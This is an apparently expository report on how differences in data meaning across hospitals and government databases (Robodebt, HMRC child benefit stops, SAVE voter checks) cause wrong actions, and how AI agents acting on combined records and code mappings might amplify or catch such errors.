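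The Data Agent Benchmark combines different systems, but its mismatches are mostly in how values are written. Once an agent has repaired the identifiers, it can rely on them. In hospital data, however, two entries that look identical can mean different things, and an agent that is good at finding matches might be more likely to combine them.

These gaps make it hard to predict performance across hospitals from the existing scores. Newer models may do better than those tested, but an agent that scored 95% on one hospital's charts could still misread every D-dimer result from another hospital. A more direct test would encode the same patient's history under two hospitals' conventions, leave out the unit type in some copies, and score whether the agent converts the values correctly or stops when it cannot. EHR-RobustGym's paired questions and PatientFlowSynth's paired charts, which differ in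 a single status, already use much of the method this test would need.

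## What changes when no person reads the record before the action

The VA's wrong drug numbers came to light because staff saw a warning about two drugs that they knew did not interact. An agent in the same position might have accepted the warning, picked another drug and moved on. Cases like this suggest an argument that leads from the clinical evidence to AI agents:

1. Differences in meaning persist even where institutions follow current standards.
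2. People who know the context often notice them.
3. An agent that acts on a record removes that reader, or moves the reader to a point after the action.
4. Agents do not reliably notice the differences themselves.
5. The same fault therefore does more damage when an agent acts on the record.

The evidence for each step comes from a different place, and some of it is thin.

### Who notices now

Differences in meaning persist under current standards. For example, FHIR leaves a result's unit optional, and laboratories disagreed about D-dimer units in proficiency tests from 2020 to 2023. Agents will very likely encounter values affected by these differences, but it is unclear how many.

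It is hard to establish that people often notice misreadings, because the known cases are the ones that somebody eventually found. These cases support the narrower claim that people notice a misreading when it produces an absurd result and they know a fact that the record lacks. Dave deBronkart knew he had never had an aneurysm, but English GPs had no comparable way to recognise a faulty heart-risk score. Replacing the human reader with an agent therefore removes a real safeguard against absurd values, but perhaps not much of one against plausible values.

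Three government programmes show what can happen when an institution acts on combined records before anyone who knows the person concerned has read them. None used an AI agent. Australia's Robodebt scheme applied fixed rules, staff at Britain's tax authority stopped child benefit after a data match, and the American citizenship checks are database searches. The programmes therefore don't show how well AI models interpret data. Investigators examined these programmes because they went wrong, so the cases also cannot show how often data matching succeeds.

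### Annual income and fortnightly benefits in Australia

Australian income support depends on what a person earned in each fortnight. The tax office's figures came from employers, who reported the total they had paid a person over a period and could give that period as the whole financial year. Robodebt, which began with pilots in 2015 and went fully online in September 2016, used these totals to look for people who had under-reported their income. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints an overview of the method by the royal commission that later investigated the scheme. If a recipient did not explain a discrepancy, the software divided the employer's total evenly over the fortnights in the period. It raised a debt wherever the average was more than the person could earn without losing benefit.

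Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, loses her job, and receives benefit for the second half, declaring no income. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year. The software spreads this evenly over 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefit. Her declarations and her employer's report are correct, but the software has treated a yearly total as if she earned it evenly across the year.

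Until Robodebt, a compliance officer read the file before the department raised a debt. Data matching found about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and staff investigated the 20,000 or so with the highest risk, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (2017). An officer contacted the recipient and, if necessary, required the employer to give more specific payment details. Staff sometimes used averages, but often the recipient had agreed that the average matched what they had earned.

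Under Robodebt, the department stopped requesting details from employers and left recipients to find them. It planned about 783,000 interventions for 2016–17, roughly 39 times the earlier number. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating debts and notifying recipients during the online phase.

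Recipients were left to catch the error, and they were badly placed to do it. Some never received the letter, and in the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact. Others logged on and confirmed the employer's total, which was what they had earned that year. Nobody had warned them that the software would then wrongly average the figure they had confirmed.

Removing the officers was one of several causes. In late 2014, government lawyers warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law, and separate policy advice said the resulting debts might be wrong, but the proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman examined the system's rules and was satisfied that the debts were accurate given the information the department had at the time, although its investigation also found that averaging had overstated some of them. The royal commission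 later listed the Ombudsman's office among the institutional checks that had failed to hinder the scheme.

Robodebt's income averaging was an explicit rule, so a lawyer could object to it before the department applied it to hundreds of thousands of people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies make such rules available to independent experts. An agent that makes the same assumption while working on one person's file may leave only a line in its log, with no rule for experts to examine.

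### Travel bookings and child benefit in Britain

In August 2025, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), Britain's tax authority, began stopping child benefit for parents who seemed to have left the country. It relied on records from the Home office, the interior ministry, which receives passengers' details before they travel. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) explains that these records include people who then cancelled or missed the trip. In one such family, a child had a seizure at the departure gate, according to The Detail's *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*. Other parents had flown out and returned by ferry, by train or across the Irish land border, but HMRC had checked only flight records.

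An outbound entry meant that someone had planned to fly, and a missing return meant that they had not flown back on a recorded flight. HMRC treated the two together as a sign of emigration if the apparent absence lasted at least 12 weeks.

The Home Office had advised HMRC that the travel data alone could not establish where someone lived. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff therefore looked people up in the Pay As You Earn (PAYE) system, which holds employers' payroll records, and dropped the case if the person had evidently kept working in the UK. For the main rollout, HMRC removed this check from the start of the process because the experienced staff were not yet available and it considered the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them.

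The period HMRC examined also grew from one year to five, although nobody there had planned it. HMRC did not notice at first because the proportion of claimants who matched stayed about the same. Because of the longer period, it sometimes questioned parents about an absence that had ended before the child was born.

The National Audit Office compared the outcomes as they stood in April 2026:

| Outcome | Pilot | First rollout |
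|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Cleared by payroll records | 527 (13%), before HMRC stopped payments | 5,327 (22%), after HMRC stopped payments |
| Undecided | 0 | 628 (3%) |

In the rollout, HMRC stopped payments in all 23,794 cases, and 14,156 of these claimants (59%) turned out to be eligible or had payroll records that cleared them. In the pilot, where the payroll check came first, HMRC stopped payments in 3,656 cases, and 1,411 of these claimants (39%) turned out to be eligible.

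The rollout's count could be somewhat too high, because HMRC later let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, so some ineligible claimants may have passed the check. The count could also rise or fall as appeals finish. The Detail reported in March 2026 that HMRC had lowered its figure for wrong suspensions from at least 71% to about 60%.

The missing check does not explain every mistake. Checking payroll records cleared only 5,327 of the 14,156 cases, and those records don't cover parents who are self-employed or out of work.

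The lawyer Raymond Sun, quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, summed up the royal commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop." The child benefit case did have humans in the loop, as HMRC told the auditors that its staff, not software, decided to suspend payments. But without the payroll check, those staff had little chance of recognising a parent who had never left the country.

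The parents noticed, and their calls to HMRC increased in early October. Around the middle of the month, HMRC recognised that it had to act. It still opened 5,240 new enquiries in the week beginning 20 October, more than in any other week, before it stopped at the end of the month. When HMRC resumed in March 2026, it restored the payroll check, added ferry and rail data, and gave claimants at least a month to reply before stopping their payments. The travel data had also led it to 9,010 ineligible claims, so the match was a useful reason to question a claim.

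### Citizenship checks on American voters

The US Department of Homeland Security runs SAVE, a system that agencies long used to check immigrants' eligibility for public benefits. In 2025 the department connected it to Social Security records and let states check their entire voter rolls against it.

A Social Security record may list someone as a noncitizen because that was true when the person got a Social Security number. According to PolitiFact, the Social Security Administration has historically relied on people to report a change of citizenship in person. If a state assumes that an entry from 2010 is still correct, it can mistake a naturalised citizen for a noncitizen. The think tank CBPP points out that the agency has long said its citizenship data can be outdated and are not definitive.

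In November 2025, county clerk Brianna Lennon learned that SAVE had flagged 74 voters in Boone County, Missouri, as potential noncitizens. The second registration form she checked had the initials of one of her staff, who had helped the man register at his naturalisation ceremony. ProPublica and The Texas Tribune report that more than half of the 74 turned out to be citizens. Missouri had told clerks to block flagged voters from voting while it checked the results. In St. Louis County, a revision in January cut the list from 691 names to 133.

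Error rates vary with which voters a state submits and how much effort it puts into checking. Missouri submitted about 6,000 voters it already had reason to doubt, a group that probably included many naturalised citizens. Texas submitted its whole roll, and in the 97 counties that gave data to ProPublica and The Texas Tribune, more than 5% of flagged voters proved to be citizens. News From The States' *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (2026) gives a figure of 22% from another examination of the system.

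These percentages are shares of the flagged voters, not of everyone searched. NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026) reports that, according to the government, SAVE had checked more than 65 million voters by September 2026 and flagged 28,635, or about one in 2,300. SAVE could therefore classify more than 99.9% of voters correctly and still be wrong about a fifth of those a state acts against.

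An agent that acts only on unusual records could act on a disproportionate number of misread ones, because misreading a value can make a record look unusual. The error rate averaged over all records would then understate the error rate among the records the agent acts on.

In June 2026 a federal judge blocked the expanded system because it violated privacy law and other statutes. In September the Supreme Court temporarily allowed the government to use it again.

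### When nobody answers the letter

In all three programmes, people who knew the facts could still object after the institution had acted or threatened to act. But the institutions also had to decide how to treat people who did not reply. Robodebt averaged their income, HMRC ended their benefit, and Texas told counties to remove voters who did not send proof of citizenship.

A missing reply can also mean that the letter went to an old address, just as an empty allergy list may only mean that nobody asked. It also hides the original error, because a person who was flagged by mistake and never answers looks the same as one who was flagged correctly. Frank Phillips, the elections administrator in Denton County, Texas, removed voters who missed the deadline, though he suspected that some of them were eligible. An agent that messages a patient before stopping a drug also needs a rule for when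 the patient doesn't reply, and the most convenient rule is to stop the drug anyway.

The three cases are good evidence that errors do more harm when someone who understands the records reads them only after the action. They are weaker evidence that removing the human reader causes the errors, because in each case someone in government had already pointed out the weakness in the data.

### Whether an agent would notice

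Unlike Robodebt's software, agents can look for more evidence when something seems odd. They often fail to do so on current benchmarks, although those benchmarks rarely combine records from several institutions.

Ahmed (2026), in *Beyond Document Retrieval*, points out that an agent can use the wrong type of identifier and write a valid query that returns an empty or incorrect result. The paper compares two simple agents on 21 questions about synthetic company data. One turned each question directly into a query and gave eight confidently wrong answers. The other first checked permissions, identities and the structure of the database, and gave no confidently wrong answers.

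The experiment is weak evidence about AI agents because both versions received questions that had already been interpreted, and they answered in less than half a millisecond, which is too fast for a large language model. It supports building such checks into software, but it shows little about what a model would notice without them.

### What an agent could do better

The people who read records now set a low standard in some respects. The VA took almost two and a half years to find its wrong drug numbers, and Robodebt's rules satisfied an official investigator. An agent could look up a field's definition every time it used the field, which a nurse on a busy ward has no time to do.

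An agent could also run cross-checks that an institution lacks the staff for. HMRC dropped the payroll check because it had too few experienced people, but an agent with access to the payroll system might have run it on all 23,794 cases. In Texas, the agency that issues driving licences had proof of citizenship for some of the voters SAVE had flagged. Officials in Potter County asked the agency about nine people and found proof for three. The secretary of state's office had not run this check or told counties to run it, but an agent could have run it for all 2,724 flagged Texans.

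Whether the agent makes the check depends partly on who sets the task. HMRC already knew what the travel data recorded, so better documentation alone would not have protected the parents. An agent told to stop every payment on the list might just have stopped them faster. Some evidence is also hard for software to use. The initials on the Boone County form meant something only to a person who knew whose they were and what that colleague had been doing that day.

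Correcting an agent may be quicker than retraining people. HMRC had to teach its new staff a simplified payroll check before it could restore many of the payments, while a developer can change the instructions for all copies of an agent at once. But somebody has to discover the fault first, and the correction affects only what the agent reads afterwards. At the VA, faulty prescriptions stayed in the database long after the patch.

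### Copies that share a misreading

People who read records differently can discover a fault by talking to each other. On a group call in November, Missouri's clerks found that many of them recognised neighbours and colleagues on their lists. About 70 of them later wrote to the speaker of the state House that there were better ways to keep noncitizens off the rolls.

Copies of one model are more likely than independent readers to make the same mistakes. Suppose two readers each miss a difference in meaning 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, both miss it 9% of the time. If the second reader is a copy that always repeats the first one's errors, both miss it 30% of the time, and the second reading creates false confidence without catching anything the first missed.

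Real models probably fall between these extremes. In Qiao and colleagues' tests on hospital charts, GPT-5.4 succeeded on all four attempts at 44.5% of the questions and failed all four at 17.6%. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a model with that success rate would fail all four attempts at only about 0.1% of questions. Its failures therefore cluster on particular questions. People might find the same questions hard, so these figures do not show whether copies of a model share more errors than a group of clinicians would.

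### More records, more wrong actions

The damage also depends on how many records the agent handles. The expected number of wrong actions is *N* × *p* × (1 − *d*), where *N* is the number of records, *p* is the share in which a difference in meaning would lead to the wrong action, and *d* is the share of those differences that the reader notices in time.

The table uses the numbers of cases from before and after Robodebt. The 1% value for *p* and the shares noticed are invented.

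| Reader | Records | Differences noticed | Wrong actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 20,000 | 60% | 80 |
| Agent | 20,000 | 40% | 120 |
| Agent | 783,000 | 40% | 4,698 |
| Agent | 783,000 | 80% | 1,566 |

An agent that notices fewer differences than the person does makes 50% more wrong actions on the same number of records. Even an agent that notices more differences than the person makes about 20 times as many wrong actions if it handles 39 times as many records. To keep the total at 80, it would have to notice about 99% of the differences.

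Agents could do more damage overall than people, even if they read records better, because they can take more actions. An individual patient would still be safer with the agent, and the benefits of the work also grow with volume. But an institution that plans to automate a task should consider how many actions the agent will take, as well as how its error rate compares with that of the staff it replaces.

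### Exposure across many sources

An agent that combines more sources is more likely to encounter a difference in meaning. If each source independently has a probability *q* of containing a difference that matters to the task, the probability that at least one of *n* sources contains one is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For 20 sources and a *q* of 1%, this is about 18%.

| Probability for each source | 5 sources | 20 sources | 50 sources |
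|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 4.9% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 18.2% | 39.5% |
| 5% | 22.6% | 64.2% | 92.3% |

The 1% is an illustration, since no study has measured the real figure, which would depend on the task. For example, a missing unit type matters for an agent that reads D-dimer results but not for one that books appointments.

A faulty mapping stays in place until someone repairs it, and it affects every patient whose records pass through it. For a hospital that connects an agent to 20 sources, the 18% result may therefore be closer to the chance of a lasting fault than to the share of patients affected. Such a fault could affect anywhere from a few patients to thousands.

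Independence is the most doubtful assumption. Hospitals often buy the same record software or send data through the same aggregator, so they can share a faulty mapping. If all 20 sources rely on one mapping with a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that any source is faulty is 1% instead of 18%, but a fault affects all 20 at once. The average number of faulty sources is 0.2 in both cases. A single faulty source will sometimes disagree with the other 19, which gives an agent a reason to investigate, but if all 20 share the fault, the agent may take their agreement as confirmation.

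## Shared codes, translation tables and unit conversion

Before an agent can compare records from 20 hospitals, someone has to work out how the hospitals' codes correspond. One option is to map each system directly to every other, which takes *n*(*n* − 1) one-way tables for *n* systems, or 380 for 20. The other is to agree on a common vocabulary and write two tables for each system, one into the vocabulary and one out of it, which takes 2*n* tables, or 40. A twenty-first system would add 40 tables in the first design and two in the second. An agent that only reads records needs just the tables into the vocabulary.

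### Two translations instead of one

Suppose one hospital's drug list has "APAP 500MG TAB" and another's has "acetaminophen 500 mg oral tablet". RxNorm describes a drug by its ingredient, strength and form, and groups equivalent names under one identifier, as *Optimizing Antihypertensive Medication Classification in Electronic Health Record-Based Data* explains. The first hospital's translation table converts its entry to that identifier. The second hospital's table converts the identifier to the name its doctors and safety checks use, so neither hospital needs to know how the other names its drugs.

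The drawback is that every value passes through two tables. If each table translates 95% of entries correctly and the errors are independent, only about 90% come through both correctly. A mistake in one hospital's table also affects its exchanges with all 19 others, whereas a mistake in a direct table affects one pair of hospitals in one direction. But engineers have 40 tables to check instead of 380, and can correct the mistake in one place.

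The tables need upkeep because the vocabularies change. *Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC®) Applied to Microbiology* reports that moving from LOINC version 2.50 to 2.64 affected several codes used by Taiwanese laboratories, and that in some cases part of a code's definition had changed without a new code replacing it. Mappings between versions can also go wrong, as the faulty QRISK2 scores in England showed.

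*LOINC implementation approaches in academic medical research centers* describes a survey of 64 American research hubs, 19 of which replied. Nearly half of the 19 had no specific budget for LOINC updates, and three did no routine updates. Three thought their funding was sufficient, five thought it was not, and seven were unsure.

### What gets lost between categories

A common vocabulary works best when both systems divide a subject in the same way. Two European projects, EHR4CR and SALUS, had very different categories even though both drew on the same family of health data standards. EHR4CR searched hospital records for patients who might join clinical trials, and SALUS searched them for side effects of drugs. *Standard-based EHR-enabled applications for clinical research and patient safety* (Daniel, Sinaci and colleagues) describes an attempt to link the two.

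EHR4CR had specific data elements, such as systolic blood pressure in mmHg, while SALUS had general ones, such as "result", which could hold a number, a category or a grade. Only 5% of the SALUS elements had an exact match in EHR4CR. In the other direction, 99% of the EHR4CR elements tested could be linked only as a narrower case of a broader SALUS element.

A link from a narrow concept to a broad one can still be useful. SALUS software attached a specific code to the general element whenever someone ran a query, so a search for blood pressure did not return results of every kind. That detail is lost if a receiving system stores "result: 150" without the code. Daniel and colleagues concluded that people still had to manage how concepts were matched.

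Some mappings merge categories on purpose. *Semantic integration of clinical laboratory tests from electronic health records* describes a library that links 2,923 LOINC codes to 719 terms for clinical findings. Its software compares a result with the normal range and converts it into one of these terms, so several glucose tests could all become "high blood glucose". This suits a researcher looking for patients with similar conditions, but a doctor adjusting an insulin dose needs the number and the type of test, which can't be recovered from the finding alone.

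The receiving format may also have no place for a fact. *FHIRconnect* (Kohler, Piera-Jiménez and colleagues, 2025) describes software that translates between FHIR and openEHR, a standard for storing detailed clinical records. Eight fields in openEHR's model of a medical procedure have no counterpart in the basic FHIR version. Translation loses their data unless the FHIR project adds its own fields, called extensions. Extensions make up about 35% of the fields in FHIR projects, and four out of five are non-standard, so another project may not recognise them.

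Kohler and colleagues converted sample records in the format that 38 German university hospitals use to share research data. They expect projects to be able to reuse about 65% of the mappings, a forecast they reached by subtracting the 35% for extensions rather than by measuring reuse.

### Drugs and allergies at Veterans Affairs and Defense

The longest-running example in live care comes from the VA and the US Department of Defense, which treat many of the same people. Congress required each department to send drug allergies in a form that the other's software could interpret. They first mapped their terms to the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which links many medical vocabularies. The departments could exchange a term only if both had mapped a term to the same UMLS concept.

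Many terms failed this test because Defense had recorded a brand name and the VA had recorded the generic drug. UMLS treated the two as separate concepts. RxNorm contains links from brands to their ingredients, so software can follow a link from the brand to a generic name that the VA knows. An analysis that mapped both departments' files again estimated how much this would help:

| Direction | Understood through UMLS | Estimated with RxNorm |
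|---|---|---|
| VA terms understood by Defense | 45% | 74% |
| Defense terms understood by the VA | 26% | 58% |

This was a large improvement, but the VA's software would still have failed to interpret 42% of the Defense terms. The percentages count entries in the two departments' mapped vocabularies, not patients' allergies. A rarely used drug counts as much as penicillin, so the share of patients' allergies that the receiving software could interpret could have been considerably higher or lower.

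Allergies are awkward to translate because people are allergic to foods and materials as well as drugs. *Meaningful Use of Electronic Health Records* cites a comparison in which neither RxNorm nor SNOMED CT was a complete solution on its own. RxNorm had the widest coverage of drug allergens, and SNOMED CT met the most criteria for a good allergy vocabulary.

The exchange was still running in 2023, when the Department of Veterans Affairs' *Clinical Health Data Repository (CHDR) Modernization Technical Manual* (2023) described how it worked for patients registered with both departments:

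1. A clinician at a VA hospital enters a drug or an allergy in the older record system.
2. Interface software writes the entry to the Health Data Repository and sends a copy to the exchange.
3. The exchange looks up the VA term in a terminology service and replaces it with the Defense term.
4. It sends the translated entry to the Defense Department's own repository.

Data from Defense follow the reverse route. The exchange has no screen of its own, so clinicians see only what reaches their usual record system. If a term fails to translate, the clinician may see a shorter medication list and assume that the patient takes fewer drugs. Warnekar, Parker and colleagues, who worked in the two departments' joint office, analysed the exchange's errors in 2018 and found that terminology errors contributed to incomplete medication profiles.

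Translation also depends on the software around it. The VA later found wrong drug numbers in the Health Data Repository, and no vocabulary can correct a prescription that arrives with another drug's valid identifier.

The departments have also tried to reduce the need for translation. In 2012 they adopted 3M's dictionary of more than 170,000 medical concepts for a planned joint record, Nextgov's *VA and DOD pick common medical vocabulary for electronic records* (2012) reported. In December 2019 they chartered an office to introduce a single record system for both, according to FEHRM's *Interoperability Modernization Strategy* (2020). Departments that share one system don't need translation tables between them. But hospitals move to it one at a time, so the VA has to connect its old and new systems until the last hospital has moved.

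### How accurately laboratories choose LOINC codes

Even a good common vocabulary fails if a laboratory picks the wrong code from it. LOINC codes are hard to choose because each combines six attributes of a test. *Harmonizing Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC) Codes and Units* notes that the information needed is rarely in one place. The substance may be in the test's name, the sample type in the order, and the method in the analyser's documentation.

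In *Correctness of Voluntary LOINC Mapping for Laboratory Tests in Three Large Institutions*, Lin, Vreeman and colleagues audited the mappings made by a national reference laboratory, a hospital group in Utah and a regional exchange in Indiana. The three had mapped 9,027 local tests to 3,669 LOINC codes. The audit covered a tenth of those codes and the 884 local tests mapped to them.

Four tests had completely unrelated codes. One institution had two tests called "EPI CELL-UR", meaning epithelial cells in urine, and had mapped both to epinephrine, the hormone also known as adrenaline. Another test, for cannabinoids, had the code for a bacterial culture. The auditors then checked the other 880 tests attribute by attribute:

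| Attribute | Correct | Wrong | Impossible to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substance measured | 755 | 14 | 111 |
| Method | 733 | 7 | 140 |
| Kind of quantity, such as mass per volume | 860 | 10 | 10 |
| Timing, such as one sample or 24 hours | 869 | 0 | 11 |
| Scale, such as a number or a category | 877 | 0 | 3 |
| Sample type | 310 | 8 | 562 |

Thirty-six of these tests had at least one error. Adding the four unrelated codes brings the total to 40 of 884, or 4.5%. Some errors only lost detail, as when a laboratory mapped one type of antibody to a code for antibodies in general. Others could mislead a doctor, such as one laboratory's filing of a count of white cells in spinal fluid under a code for blood.

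The true error rate is probably higher, because the auditors could not verify the sample type for 64% of the tests. They had only the local names and a summary of the results, and many names did not mention the sample. Of the 318 tests whose sample type they could verify, eight were wrong. At the same rate, the other 562 would include about 14 more errors.

Some local tests have no suitable shared code. In a related study of three institutions, Lin, Vreeman and colleagues (2011) first set aside local codes that were of no use to other institutions. Two institutions could then map at least 99% of their data, weighted by how often each code appeared. The third, a reference laboratory, reached only 79%.

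#### Disagreement with the manufacturer

Manufacturers of laboratory equipment now publish catalogues of recommended LOINC codes so that laboratories do not have to guess. *Encoding laboratory testing data* (Cholan, Pappas and colleagues, 2022) compares three manufacturers' catalogues with the codes used at five American medical centres. For 136 of 331 tests (41%), the centres used a different code from the one the manufacturer recommended.

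Many of the centres' codes were valid but less specific than the manufacturer's, so this figure is not an error rate. For instance, a centre might use a code for a hepatitis C antibody test that did not name the method. Two centres coded urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, as mass per volume, while the catalogue listed moles per volume. American laboratories normally report it by mass, so the centres' code was probably right for their results and the catalogue's would have been wrong.

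One centre supplied 108 of the 136 mismatches. It had named only the manufacturer's product line, not the exact instrument, so the comparison there was less precise. At the other four centres, the codes differed for 28 of 132 tests, or 21%. Cholan and colleagues also found codes that LOINC had retired and others that had never been LOINC codes. They had chosen the centres partly for their strong information technology, so less well-equipped laboratories may do worse.

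### Standard documents that differ

Similar variation appears in whole documents. To qualify for federal incentives, American record systems had to produce patient summaries in a standard format called C-CDA. In 2014 a group of researchers and software vendors examined 91 sample documents from 21 products. They recorded 615 errors or variations in how the documents expressed data and grouped them into 11 problem areas. Some broke the standard, but the standard allowed others.

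The samples show that certification did not make documents from different products interchangeable, though they do not show how often such differences led software to misread real patients' documents.

### Research databases, where doubtful values can be left out

Most of the best results come from research databases. The review *Knowledge Representation and Management* summarises a study in which McDonald and colleagues examined 179 million test results from two such databases. They found an overall mapping error rate of 4.6%, close to the rate in Lin and colleagues' audit. An algorithm that detected and corrected the errors reduced the rate to 0.1%.

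Software can find such errors because a test's results are evidence of what it measures. Lin and colleagues give the example of two tests both named "red blood cells". If one typically gives about 1,500 cells per cubic millimetre and the other more than 4 million per microlitre (the same volume), the first is a count in spinal fluid and the second a count in blood. A program can profile each test by its average, spread and units, and compare the profile with those of tests whose codes are known. An earlier project matched tests across three institutions this way with 81% accuracy.

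#### Recovering missing units

Profiles can help with units too. If the unit is known, conversion is simple arithmetic, but the factor depends on the test. To convert mg/dL to µmol/L, a program multiplies by 88.4 for creatinine and by 55.5 for glucose, because their molecules have different masses. The program therefore needs the correct test code to convert the number. If the unit is missing, it cannot determine whether conversion is needed.

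The National COVID Cohort Collaborative (N3C), which pooled American patients' records for COVID-19 research, faced this problem with data from 55 contributors. Its researchers chose 52 measurements and picked one standard unit for each. They wrote a formula for every other unit, had clinicians review the formulas, converted the values and removed any outside a plausible range.

Some contributors had sent no units at all for a test. The researchers compared the spread of those values with the pooled values from all contributors, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. This test takes two sets of numbers and calculates, for every value *x*, the share of each set that is at or below *x*. Its result is the largest gap between the two shares:

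*D* = max |*F*₁(*x*) − *F*₂(*x*)|

If a hospital's unlabelled creatinine results mostly lie between 50 and 120, the hospital almost certainly used µmol/L. *D* is close to 1 when the program compares these results with results in mg/dL, which are mostly near 1, and much smaller when it compares them with results in µmol/L.

The N3C team converted about 88% of the values that had units, and inferred a unit for about 78% of the records that had none. The second figure does not show how many of the inferred units were right. The inference method is most convincing when the possible units differ by a large factor. It is less convincing for the two types of D-dimer unit, which differ by a factor of about two, because a hospital with sicker patients could have results that differ by as much. The method also needs many results from one laboratory, so an agent with a single unlabelled result could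 not use it without outside data.

#### The same drug, recorded for different reasons

Sources may not be comparable even after researchers translate nearly every entry. *Medication data harmonization and utilization patterns during pregnancy* combined data from insurance claims, EHRs and a health information exchange, and matched 99.7% of the drug components to RxNorm. However, the sources agreed much less on which drugs pregnant patients used most often.

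The translation identified each drug, but it did not show whether a source listed the drug because a doctor had prescribed it or because a pharmacy had supplied it.

Researchers can easily exclude entries that they cannot translate. *lab*, a software package for preparing laboratory data, writes "NA" beside any local code that is missing from the user's mapping table, so the researcher can leave those results out. Excluding them may bias a study if most of the unmatched codes come from one hospital, but no patient's treatment depends on the excluded results.

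### Live care, where every value belongs to a patient

A hospital cannot delete a drug from a patient's list in the same way when its code can't be translated, because the patient is still taking it and the next prescriber needs to know. Some record software therefore leaves the decision to a person. Eyefinity's *Reconciling Imported Medications and Allergies* describes a product for eye clinics that opens a window when an imported drug or allergy has no valid RxNorm code, prompting the user to choose a replacement entry. The user can dismiss the window, but it reappears the next time someone opens the chart. Until someone chooses a replacement, the software's interaction checks cannot take the drug into account.

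This design is sensible for occasional gaps. It would work less well at the rates in the VA and Defense exchange, where clinicians would see the window constantly. It also catches only missing codes, since a wrong but valid code doesn't open the window.

Even correct codes do not always make test results comparable. *Analysis of laboratory data transmission between two healthcare institutions* examined nine tests at two institutions that exchange results through a widely used platform. The institutions' LOINC codes differed for three of the six tests studied most closely. Causes included retired codes and codes for the wrong sample type or method.

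Those six tests also produced very different values, even when sharing a code was appropriate. Manufacturers had not calibrated them to a common reference material, so two instruments could give different numbers for the same substance. Results were comparable for a metabolic panel whose manufacturers had calibrated to a common reference material. An agent that sees the same code and unit at both institutions could still mistake a change of laboratory for a change in the patient. A translation table can correct for this only if someone has measured how the two instruments differ.

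Programs that use translated records can have faulty lists of their own. Wright, Nelson and colleagues describe nine cases from various healthcare organisations in which safety alerts failed because of how a patient takes a drug. A common cause was that a list meant only for drugs that act throughout the body also included eye drops, ear drops or creams. For example, a reminder to prescribe a beta blocker after a heart attack might not appear because the patient already uses one as eye drops for glaucoma. The drug's code is correct, but the reminder's list doesn't distinguish between the two uses. Wright and colleagues consider such errors common, though nine cases cannot show how often they happen.

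### Mapping with AI

Choosing thousands of codes by hand is slow, but AI models can suggest mappings quickly. *Large Language Models for Automating Structured Clinical Data Standardization* (Riquelme Tornel, Costa del Amo and Martínez Costa, 2025) tested this by having models match columns in the MIMIC-IV hospital tables to fields in FHIR.

In the easier test, each table came with a description of its purpose and its columns. A search program compared the description with those of 45 types of FHIR item and picked the closest, which was the right one for all 17 tables. For a table of patients' fluid output, it picked "Observation". A language model then received the table and the structure of the chosen FHIR type, and proposed a field for each column.

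The second test used data closer to what a hospital might provide. The researchers put 68 columns into one table in random order and removed the descriptions of the original tables. The program grouped similar columns and offered the model five possible FHIR types for each group. The correct type was among the five 94% of the time.

| Model | Columns matched correctly, with full descriptions | Columns matched correctly, in one shuffled table |
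|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67–74% | 68–70% |
| Llama 3.2 405B | 44–53% | 54–58% |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, but they are too narrow to show how the models would do at another hospital. If a model's true accuracy were 70%, the random choice of 119 columns would by itself give a range of about 62% to 78%. The published ranges probably reflect how much the scores varied between runs on the same columns.

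The researchers had also removed 64 of the original 183 columns before the first test, because they were redundant or had no workable place in FHIR. This made the task easier than a real migration, in which someone has to notice that a column has no counterpart. A model that always proposes a field would match such a column to the wrong one.

Incomplete descriptions of the source data caused difficulties, and the models sometimes invented answers. No one approved individual mappings during the tests. The researchers scored the output against mappings made by people and left a tool for expert review to future work. If a model maps 119 columns at 70% accuracy, about 36 are wrong, and a reviewer has to find them among 83 correct ones that look much the same. The study did not measure how long this takes, so it does not show whether the method saves work.

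GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models would probably score higher. But in Zanoli and colleagues' 2026 tests on business databases, an agent built on a newer model also worked without anyone approving its mappings, and most of its finished tables contained errors.

Both tests mainly measure whether AI can put data in the right place. A model can correctly match a column called "result" to the value field of a FHIR Observation without identifying which type of D-dimer unit the laboratory used.

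## Giving agents written definitions of the data

If an agent misreads a field because nobody told it what the field means, the obvious remedy is to give it a written definition. Experiments in 2026 tested definitions ranging from a single sentence to a full dictionary of a company's data. The definitions often raised agents' scores, sometimes by a lot, but they also led to new errors when they were incomplete or when agents relied on them instead of looking at the data.

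### Matched charts with four possible answers

The most direct test on health records is PatientFlowSynth, a set of synthetic charts that Cuturrufo and colleagues published in November 2026. An agent checks a claim against one patient's chart, for example that the patient received a flu vaccine at the most recent completed follow-up visit. It can search the chart but not change it, and it then chooses one of four labels and cites the records that justify the choice.

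| Vaccination records for that visit | Correct label |
|---|---|
| One with the status "completed" | Supported |
| One with the status "not-done" | Refuted |
| One of each | Conflicting evidence |
| Neither | Insufficient evidence |

The researchers make all four versions of the chart from the same patient and ask the same question about each. Only the records that determine the answer differ, so an agent that replies "supported" every time has evidently ignored them. The researchers build 18,000 tasks from 225 patients and 18 question templates.

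The main score, strict success, requires the agent to finish the task, get every label right, cite exactly one of the accepted sets of records, and have retrieved every cited record itself. If the answer depends on a complete search, a single reply must also have contained every matching record.

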